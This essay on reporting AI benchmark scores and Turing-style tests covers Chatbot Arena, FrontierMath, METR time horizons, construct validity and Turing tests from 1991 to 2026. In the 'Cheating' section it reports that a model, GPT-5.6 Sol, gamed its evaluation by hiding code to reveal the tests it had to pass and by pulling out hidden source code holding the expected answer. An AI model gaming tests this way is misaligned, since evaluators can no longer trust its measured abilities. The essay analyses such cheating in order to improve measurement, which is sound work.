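The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model d points ahead of another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time.

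In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found a few companies had tested many unreleased versions privately and could choose which one to put on the public leaderboard. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

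As an experiment, they also submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also disputed a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, objecting that the size of the effect depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the simulated advantage, about 100 points from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena's own analysis put the advantage at about 11 points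 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote.

Both sides are partly right about the identical copies. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer that can publish whichever copy scores higher benefits from the noise, which in this case made a difference of four places in the ranking. Even Arena's figure of 11 points, equivalent to winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%, could change the order of closely matched models.

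Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena proposed to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit each company's private versions, for example to three at a time.

The label wouldn't show how many versions had done badly. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena ignored this point in its first response, since the missing scores would help people judge how good a company is at building useful models. Publishing all the scores, with unreleased versions identified only by number, would solve this and reveal fairly little to competitors.

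Private testing can also help a company train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test was a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result didn't show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard. It also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Neither side was neutral, since Arena was defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on it.

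Selective reporting also affects news that AI has solved famous mathematical problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The solutions are real, but readers can't work out a success rate from them without knowing how many problems the model attempted and at what cost.

Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other models solved none. This is a fair comparison at that price, but it doesn't show what the models could do with a larger budget or expert guidance.

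### Unlike conditions

Some published scores differ because the models took the test under different conditions. A model that can run computer code can check its arithmetic, and one with more computing power can reason for longer. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, affects what the model can see, remember and do.

A report that gives a model's score for several attempts at each problem should also give its score for one attempt, because readers can't work out one from the other. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, it will solve 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the problems. Another model might have a 50% chance on a fifth of the problems and no chance on the rest. It also scores 10% with one attempt, but only about 20% with ten.

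FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, provides an early example of mismatched test conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI said its model o3 could solve 25% of the problems, far more than any other model. Epoch AI later tested the released model and got about 10%.

Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's chief research officer attributed o3's higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power to answer. OpenAI had also published a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's result. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the problem set had also grown, from 180 to 290 problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

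Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap of 15 points on sets of 180 and 290 problems is about four standard errors. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gap came from each of the other causes. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that it solved over 32% of the problems in OpenAI's test with a Python tool, but 11% in Epoch AI's. OpenAI's figures may have been accurate, but they were a poor guide to the performance a customer would get.

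In June 2026, Epoch AI released a major update to FrontierMath that has since dealt with errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The new version has 295 problems in its main set and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private, and a score of 98% on those would mean one wrong answer.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. If a future model solved all 41 problems, its one-problem lead over Astra wouldn't show that it was better. Because so many problems were corrected, the old o3 scores also aren't strictly comparable with the new ones.

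Epoch AI now publishes the exact prompt, software tools and limits for its FrontierMath test. A model can use up to a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and has to submit its answer if it reaches 660,000. Outsiders can use these details to repeat the test or explain why their own result differs. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

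Mismatched conditions are still a problem with newer tests. OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that the foundation had got 99.9% with an adapter for the developer's system, but 62.7% with its standard harness. A headline that gives only one score will mislead some readers, because the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable software, and the lower one is better for comparing Astra with other models that used the standard harness.

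A short statement of conditions beside the score would prevent most of these mistakes:

| Condition | What to state beside the score |
|---|---|
| Tools | Whether the model could run code or search the web, and which harness it used |
| Attempts | How many it had, how the testers chose the final answer, and the score for a single attempt |
| Computing power | The limit on tokens, time or money for each question |
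| Model | The exact version, and whether customers can use it with the same settings |
| Test | The version of the benchmark and the number of questions |

### Cheating

Even under identical conditions, a model may get a high score without doing the work. METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 11 hours refers to tasks that take a person 11 hours, not to how long the model works, and the model may finish them much faster.

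METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the result depended enormously on its choice.

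| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Someone who saw only the 270-hour figure would have thought Sol was far ahead of both.

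The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers ignore those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would then be well beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it, respectively.

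None of the methods recovers the model's true ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make the score too low. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the usual method can make the score too high if testers miss cheating.

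METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not much more capable than the best existing models. METR's openness let readers examine this judgement, although OpenAI had to approve the text. If METR had published only its standard figure, readers would not have known how unreliable it was.

Testers should report how often a model cheated and give the score under each reasonable way of counting those runs. They can also repair the faulty tasks and run them again, which is the only one of these remedies that produces better data. They should also check the instructions, because METR thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

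### Harder measurements

Five months later, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

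A computer can't mark such tasks, so the scores depend on the opinions of human judges. Leaving the tasks out would make the results neater but hide a weakness. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

Long tasks also need long human trials for comparison, and such trials are expensive. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By March, METR (2026) had found that its results were growing more sensitive to the choice of statistical method, because the best models could do most of the tasks. Correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

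*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could multiply or divide a model's time horizon by 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore a safer headline than any one model's horizon, though this check couldn't rule out a bias from giving the hardest tasks to the most skilled people.

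Equal multiples on the chart don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing time horizons with diagnostic plots that show such irregularities.

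### What the test measures

A precise score, reported honestly with a clear description of the test conditions, can still mislead if the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a test of "reasoning" has poor construct validity if models can pass it by remembering facts.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks, which came from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded how the papers defined the ability being tested and what evidence they gave that the benchmark measured it.

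| What the benchmark paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people, so two sound tests of it could rank the same models differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

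The counts are approximate. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and those could be better or worse.

The source of a benchmark's questions can limit what its score means. Over a quarter of the benchmarks used material at least partly because it was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without a calculator. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

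They also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for that subject, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. Treating a score on it as a measure of "logical reasoning" is misleading, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. They suggest measuring those skills separately and studying the models' mistakes. If most errors come from misreading the question, a low score is poor evidence of weak reasoning.

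Comparing benchmarks can provide another check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different tests of the same ability should produce related scores (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark's scores correlated more closely with those of reading tests than with those of other mathematics tests, its name would be misleading.

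Benchmark results can agree with one another and still mislead if none of the benchmarks resembles real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts benchmark results into time horizons and compares them with AI companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

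Naam's ratios compare quantities that the companies and METR measured in different ways, so they are not estimates of how much METR's method exaggerates. But they do show that turning a benchmark score into a claim about jobs is risky. "The model can do 11 hours of a programmer's work" goes well beyond METR's evidence on Sol. A more accurate headline would be "The model completes about half of the test programming tasks that take people 11 hours, but cheating makes this figure very uncertain".

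## How to report a Turing-style test

A Turing-style test has no answer key, so its score depends on who the judges are, how long they talk, what character the machine plays and how convincing the human participants seem. The same model can fail with one set of instructions and pass with another, so a headline about such a test is even easier to get wrong than one about a benchmark.

### The Loebner competition of 1991

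On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum held what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a theatre equipment manufacturer, had founded a yearly prize for the most human-like computer program. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who helped referee the event, argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the competition had no clear purpose.

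The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it restricted the test. Each player, human or machine, had a single topic, and judges had to keep to it and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computing. Each judge ranked the players from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

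The plan was for six programs and four people to talk to each judge for about 15 minutes. But some of the rented computers failed, and after nearly two hours the committee started with only two people. It also cut each conversation to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines.

The winner was Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges thought it was human, and the *San Jose Mercury News* ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". This was true only of the winner. Across all six programs, the judges gave 60 verdicts, of which eight (13%) were "human". On average, they ranked both people above every program. With only ten judges, the 95% confidence interval for the winner's 50% runs from 24% to 76%.

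The rules may have caused some of the errors. The judges knew that at least two players were human, and after the computers failed there were exactly two. Any judge who mistook a person for a computer therefore had to call a computer human to reach the minimum of two. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the contest, replied that the instructions could have forced a mistake in only two cases, but that is still a quarter of the eight mistakes.

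Even the number of judges who mistook a person for a computer is uncertain. Shieber wrote that three judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Epstein said only two judges had made such a mistake. A published table of all the verdicts would have shown which count was right.

Weintraub won by choosing a topic that excused his program's failures. When a judge asked for a joke, the program remarked on the weather and then turned the judge's own words into a question. This would have looked like a fault on any other topic, but here it could pass for whimsy. Shieber compared the trick to PARRY, an earlier program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, who also change the subject and ignore questions.

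After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules didn't allow. A reader told only that the program fooled half the judges would not know that the rules banned the best-known way to catch it.

Supporters said the prize would teach the public about AI. Shieber replied that "there is a difference between publicity and increased public understanding", and that such events tend to produce publicity. Another newspaper had called the test a breakthrough, and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. Epstein concluded from the weak programs that there had been little progress in 25 years. Shieber thought this was also wrong, because the field had made progress that the contest couldn't measure. He compared the contest to a yearly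 prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, when contestants would have won by putting bigger springs on their shoes and nobody would have had time to invent the wing.

Loebner answered that people had discussed the Turing test for decades without trying it, and that his contest had stimulated interest and introduced the test to a wide public. He quoted a proverb that seeing something once is better than hearing about it a thousand times. He thought a reliable annual prize would give contestants time to work towards distant goals, and that even work on springs might lead to useful discoveries about them.

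Loebner also said that a magazine had misquoted him. Shieber had quoted the magazine, in which Loebner appeared to say that nobody was doing anything about AI, and had remarked that thousands of AI researchers would be surprised to hear it. Loebner said he had been talking about the Turing test.

Loebner was probably right that the contest made the test better known, but he gave no evidence that it gave people a more accurate idea of what computers could do. Organisers could have got most of the publicity and caused less confusion by giving reporters the restrictions, the human players' results and a few transcripts along with the winner's score. A few lines in which Weintraub's program repeated a judge's words would have corrected the impression the headline left.

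### Eugene Goostman

On 6 and 7 June 2014, the University of Reading ran a Turing test at the Royal Society. Each of 30 judges questioned two hidden players at the same time for five minutes. Ten judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human. The chatbot played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in knowledge, much as whimsy had given Weintraub's program an excuse.

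The University of Reading announced on 8 June that a machine had passed the Turing test "for the very first time". It called this a "historic milestone" and predicted that it would go down in history as one of the most exciting. In *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release*, the science journalist Simon Singh published the emails in which he challenged the university over these words.

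The university treated the 30% in Turing's prediction as a pass mark, and Goostman scored 33%. But even if 30% were the right mark, 30 judges are too few to show that the program had reached it. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

[0.333 + 0.064 ± 0.180] / 1.128

or about 19% to 51%. Goostman's true rate could easily have been well below 30%.

Huma Shah, who coordinated the tests, told Singh that Goostman had scored 29.17% in 2012 and 25% in 2008. If the 2012 figure also came from about 30 verdicts, the interval for the improvement from 2012 to 2014 runs from −19 to +26 percentage points. A program with a true rate of 29.17% would fool ten or more of 30 judges about 37% of the time. These results therefore don't show that the program improved between its "failure" in 2012 and its "pass" in 2014.

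The 2012 figure is also hard to interpret. Shah described it as a share of 30 judges, but eight judges would be 26.67% and nine would be 30%. The figure matches 7 out of 24, so it may be a share of conversations. This is a good reason for testers to publish counts as well as percentages.

A program is more likely to pass by chance if it enters several events. Suppose a program fools 25% of judges on average and the pass mark is 30%. It has about a 33% chance of passing a single event with 30 judges, and a 69% chance of passing at least one of three such events. An announcement of a first pass should therefore include the program's earlier scores alongside the new one.

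Shah defended the design. The conversations were unrestricted, unlike those of 1991, and the judges included adults and teenagers from many occupations. A team led by John Barnden of the University of Birmingham had checked the scores without knowing who the judges were. The event was open to the public, and the organisers planned to submit the results and conversations for peer review. Shah challenged critics to run their own tests.

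These are real strengths, but they don't answer Singh's objection, which was to the press release. Checking the scores doesn't make "historic milestone" a fair description of them. Shah herself called Goostman's performance "not unusual or unexpected" given the earlier results. That is a reasonable reading of 25%, 29% and 33%, and it is very hard to reconcile with the announcement.

Charles Heymann, the university's head of news, said the release reflected the academics' own assessment. He acknowledged that people disagreed about whether the Turing test had a pass mark. He said that Kevin Warwick, one of the organisers, had been careful not to talk up the program's technical ability, and that journalists "are not automatons" who repeat whatever they receive. The university changed its description of Goostman two days after the announcement. Shah said the word "supercomputer" had caused concern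 because people who tried the chatbot online found it wasn't what they had imagined.

Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt put more of the blame on reporters for repeating the claim, under a headline saying that everyone should know better. Singh agreed that uncritical journalists shared the blame, but thought the problem started with the release. He was right, because although reporters could have looked up Turing's paper, only the university could have put the earlier scores, the character the program played and the disagreement over the pass mark into the text they were working from. A plain announcement might have read: "A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. It did about as well in 2012."

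### GPT-4.5 and its persona

The evidence became much stronger with large language models. Jones and Bergen posted their three-party study as a preprint in 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026.

The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human player. Judges had up to five minutes per game. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

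Some models got only the short instruction to seem human and background such as recent news. Others also got the persona prompt, which told them to play a young introvert who uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that finds keywords and turns the user's statements into questions.

| Machine player | Students picked it as the human | Prolific users picked it | Both groups |
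|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The 95% interval for GPT-4.5 with its persona is about 67% to 78%, so chance can't explain the result. In both groups, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, it scored 36%. That is higher than the 33% that the University of Reading had called a historic pass, but Jones and Bergen did not count it as a robust pass.

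The researchers published their pass rule before collecting the data. A machine passed if judges were not significantly better than chance at finding the human. They discuss a weakness of this rule, which is that inattentive judges who guess at random would pass any machine. In a very small study, a machine could also pass by fooling only three of ten judges, because seven correct answers out of ten is not significantly better than chance.

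Including ELIZA in the test helps check whether the judges are paying attention. They picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were attentive enough to spot a weak program. In the other 23% of cases, some judges reasoned that ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The journal version adds a test with GPT-5, because OpenAI had since retired GPT-4.5. 205 Prolific users played 396 games of 15 minutes each. With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games and LLaMa in 56%, but picked ELIZA in only 17%. GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed by the original rule.

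The longer test answers the objection that judges ran out of time, but it doesn't show that time makes no difference. Comparing GPT-5's 59% with GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't isolate the effect of time, because they are different models. LLaMa's score among Prolific users fell from 65% to 56% in the longer test, but a drop of that size could be due to chance.

### The headlines about GPT-4.5

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* announced the journal article. It is better than the 2014 release because it mentions the persona prompt in its first key point, gives the scores without the persona, and explains how important the prompt was.

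It still contains mistakes that would mislead a careful reader. It states that each language model got a persona, but GPT-4o never did. It also says that the baseline systems did far worse, which suggests that newer models imitate people much better than older ones. But that comparison is between GPT-4.5 with a persona and GPT-4o without one. In an earlier two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

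The university's announcement also calls the study the first rigorous test of language models with Turing's method. As in 2014, "first" was the weakest part of the claim, because Jones and Bergen themselves mention earlier three-party tests, in which judges spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

News headlines left out more. On 9 June, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) summed up the result as two advanced models convincing people that they were human. The same day, *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) gave GPT-4.5's 73% in the summary below the headline.

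| What the headline suggests | What Jones and Bergen found |
|---|---|
| AI in general passes | Three models passed when told how to behave; GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did not pass reliably without the persona |
| AI passes more reliably than people | GPT-4.5 clearly beat the human players and GPT-5 narrowly did; LLaMa did so with one group but not the other |
| The result describes AI now | OpenAI had retired the most successful model before the article appeared |

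The phrase "more reliably than humans" is defensible for GPT-4.5, since a three-party test compares the machine directly with people. But the model was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang, while the human players had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that the players might have matched the model if they had been given the same instructions. Future testers should try this, since it would help separate the model's skill from the appeal of the character.

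### Marcus's objection

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the 2025 preprint set a low bar, because fooling ordinary people for a few minutes is much easier than fooling a trained judge for hours. He calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility. He sees the 2025 persona, a slangy young introvert, as the same kind of trick as Goostman, the 2014 chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, and he notes that Goostman contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

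The comparison with Goostman is fair as far as the persona goes, but Goostman persuaded only a third of 30 judges, while GPT-4.5 beat real people in nearly three-quarters of 254 games. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can fail for superficial reasons but can't win by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the person beside it. Their reply is only partly convincing, because judges most often explained their choices by style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase, and a prompt can get a model to write that way.

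Marcus also wrote that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when the model had no persona. ELIZA scored 23% and GPT-4o scored 21%, but a two-point gap is well within chance with about 130 games each. He could accurately have written that GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

His objection is strongest against the claim that passing proves intelligence. But his conclusion that the result hardly matters doesn't follow. If people are gullible, a machine that exploits their gullibility can help someone commit fraud. In the university's announcement, Cameron Jones describes the test as a game in which the models have to lie, and they turn out to be good at it. A fraudster needs only a few minutes with an ordinary person, which is very close to the conditions of the experiment.

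### Turing's own design

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, argue that recent studies depart from Turing's instructions, especially by limiting games to five minutes, although Turing set no time limit.

In 37 games with no time limit, a judge questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo. Another 37 games, run for comparison, followed Turing's original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges identified the machine in 36 games (97%) but the man in only 16 (43%). By this standard, GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes, and the games with the machine took 14 minutes on average.

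Temtsin and colleagues concluded that extravagant claims about language models passing the test were unsupported. Like the claim that "AI has passed", this generalizes too far. They tested one model with one prompt, which told it to answer in formal language and seldom ask questions, whereas GPT-4.5 won using slang. The difference between 97% detection in one study and 27% in the other could come from the prompt, the model, the judges or the time limit. The time limit is not an obvious explanation, because longer games had no significant effect on accuracy in Temtsin and colleagues' own data.

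One study recommends that tests comparing a machine with chance last at least 14 to 23 minutes. Jones and Bergen added 15-minute games, which fall within this range, and the models still passed. Neither study recruited expert judges or paid people for correct answers, so neither is conclusive about how well people can do.

### The 72,191 tests

The largest of the four studies, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. It reported 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. These were not 72,191 conversations between a judge and a machine, though most readers would picture that.

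An earlier version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, September 2025) sets out the method. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. They then showed other people one answer at a time and asked whether a human or a machine had produced it. Each judgement counts as a test. In the captioning task, which accounts for 22,680 of the judgements, a judge saw a picture with a one-sentence description. For conversations, judges read a finished exchange between two speakers and couldn't ask any questions.

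Zhang and colleagues call these tests "Turing-like" because they differ from Turing's game. They summarise each task with a detectability score, the average of how often judges recognised human answers as human and how often they recognised AI answers as AI. A score of 0.5 means judges did no better than guessing, and 1 means they were always right. The last column compares the judges with a simple computer program trained to do the same job.

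| Task | Human answers recognised | AI answers recognised | Human judges' score | Trained program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Giving a word that goes with another | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | Higher than people's |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66, from single sentences |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | Lower than people's |
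| Naming three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A report of this study needs both recognition rates. The judges tended to answer "human", but they said it more often about people (66%) than about machines (53%), so they could tell the two apart slightly. Reporting only that "People recognise AI conversation only 47% of the time" makes them seem worse than chance. A single overall score can also hide a bias, because a judge who called everything human would get 0.5 whether or not any particular machine was convincing.

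The researchers also ran a live conversation test, which had the opposite result. Each judge chose the topics and used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same time. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the human players tried to sound like machines.

Judges were perfect at first partly because the model gave itself away, for instance by refusing a question and explaining that it was an AI. The people also typed on phones, so their speed and message length may have been clues. When the researchers switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled and ran 188 more trials, judges made some mistakes, but they did better as the conversation went on.

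These results don't contradict each other, because judges in a live test can look for a weak point, while judges who read a fixed text have only what it contains. The 72,191 judgements give a precise estimate for people who come across text or captions written by someone else, as often happens online, but they are poor evidence about a suspicious person who can ask questions.

The age of the models matters too. Many of the systems were old by October 2026, including GPT-3 and Word2Vec, a program from before modern chatbots that finds related words. A score near 0.5 is surprising for systems this old. A version of GPT-4o scored between 0.44 and 0.56 across all six tasks, so people could hardly tell its answers from human ones. These results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

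The day after publication, Antipov (2026) wrote in the Russian-language *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* that humanity had failed the Turing test and that the machines were smarter than the judges. The first claim leaves out the live test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, in which the judges made no mistakes.

The second claim rests on the trained programs, which beat people on most tasks. But the programs had studied many labelled examples, while most of the human judges had seen none. The researchers retrained the programs on only as many examples as some judges had received. People then beat the programs at spotting AI captions and did about as well with conversations, though the program kept its lead on word association. A program trained on some chatbots and tested on others did slightly worse than people at conversations. This matters in practice because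 someone trying to catch a bot usually doesn't know which model is behind it.

The study's abstract states without qualification that simple AI judges outperformed humans. The limits of that finding are in the main text, where few reporters will look for them. People outside the field often read only a paper's abstract, so researchers should include the most important limit there.

### What to state in the report

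A report on a Turing-style test should let a reader picture one judge making one decision. The items in the table are enough for that, and most can be described in a sentence each.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Format | Whether judges asked questions or read finished text, and whether they compared two players or assessed one |
| Duration | The time limit, the typical length and the number of messages |
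| Judges | How many there were, how the testers found them, what they knew about AI and what they were forbidden to ask |
| Human players | Who they were and what the testers told them to do |
| Machine | The exact version, the full prompt, any character it played and any delay added to its replies |
| Baselines | The score of a weak chatbot, and of the same model without its special prompt |
| Pass rule | The rule, the reason for it and the date when the testers fixed it |
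| Results | Counts and intervals for every machine and every group of judges, with the scores from earlier events |
| Transcripts | All of them, with names removed, and with each judge's verdict and reasons |
| Limits | What a pass does not show |

It is easy to forget to report which questions judges were forbidden to ask. In the 2026 study, judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the model to ignore its instructions. These tactics resemble the gibberish that Weintraub suggested and the 1991 rules prohibited. A contest that bans them measures only how well a machine handles polite conversation.

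Reports should also describe the judges' expertise precisely and avoid saying simply that experts can or can't tell AI from humans. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts and found them better than other people at recognising AI text, but no better at recognising human text.

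Testers need to choose the pass rule before they see the scores, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another. Requiring only that a machine's score be "not significantly below 50%" is generous, since a smaller study makes it easier to pass. A stricter rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above a figure such as 40%.

| Player and judges | Games won | 95% interval | Not significantly below 50% | Whole interval above 40% |
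|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, both groups | 185 of 254 | 67% to 78% | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 51% to 67% | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa with persona, students | 49 of 108 | 36% to 55% | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific users | 32 of 76 | 32% to 53% | Pass | Fail |

The 40% figure is only an example, and choosing it after the fact would be unfair to the researchers, who followed the rule they had registered. The stricter rule also needs more games. A machine that judges truly couldn't tell from a person would meet it only about half the time with 100 games, and about four times in five with 200. But the stricter rule gives testers a reason to run larger studies, whereas the generous rule encourages smaller ones.

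Publishing the full prompt is slightly risky because it shows others how to make a bot seem human. Jones and Bergen were still right to publish theirs, because anyone can think of asking a model to use slang, and without the prompt nobody could judge how much the model's assigned character contributed to the result. Transcripts also help, because they show whether a machine won because it was enjoyable to talk to or because its human rival barely replied.

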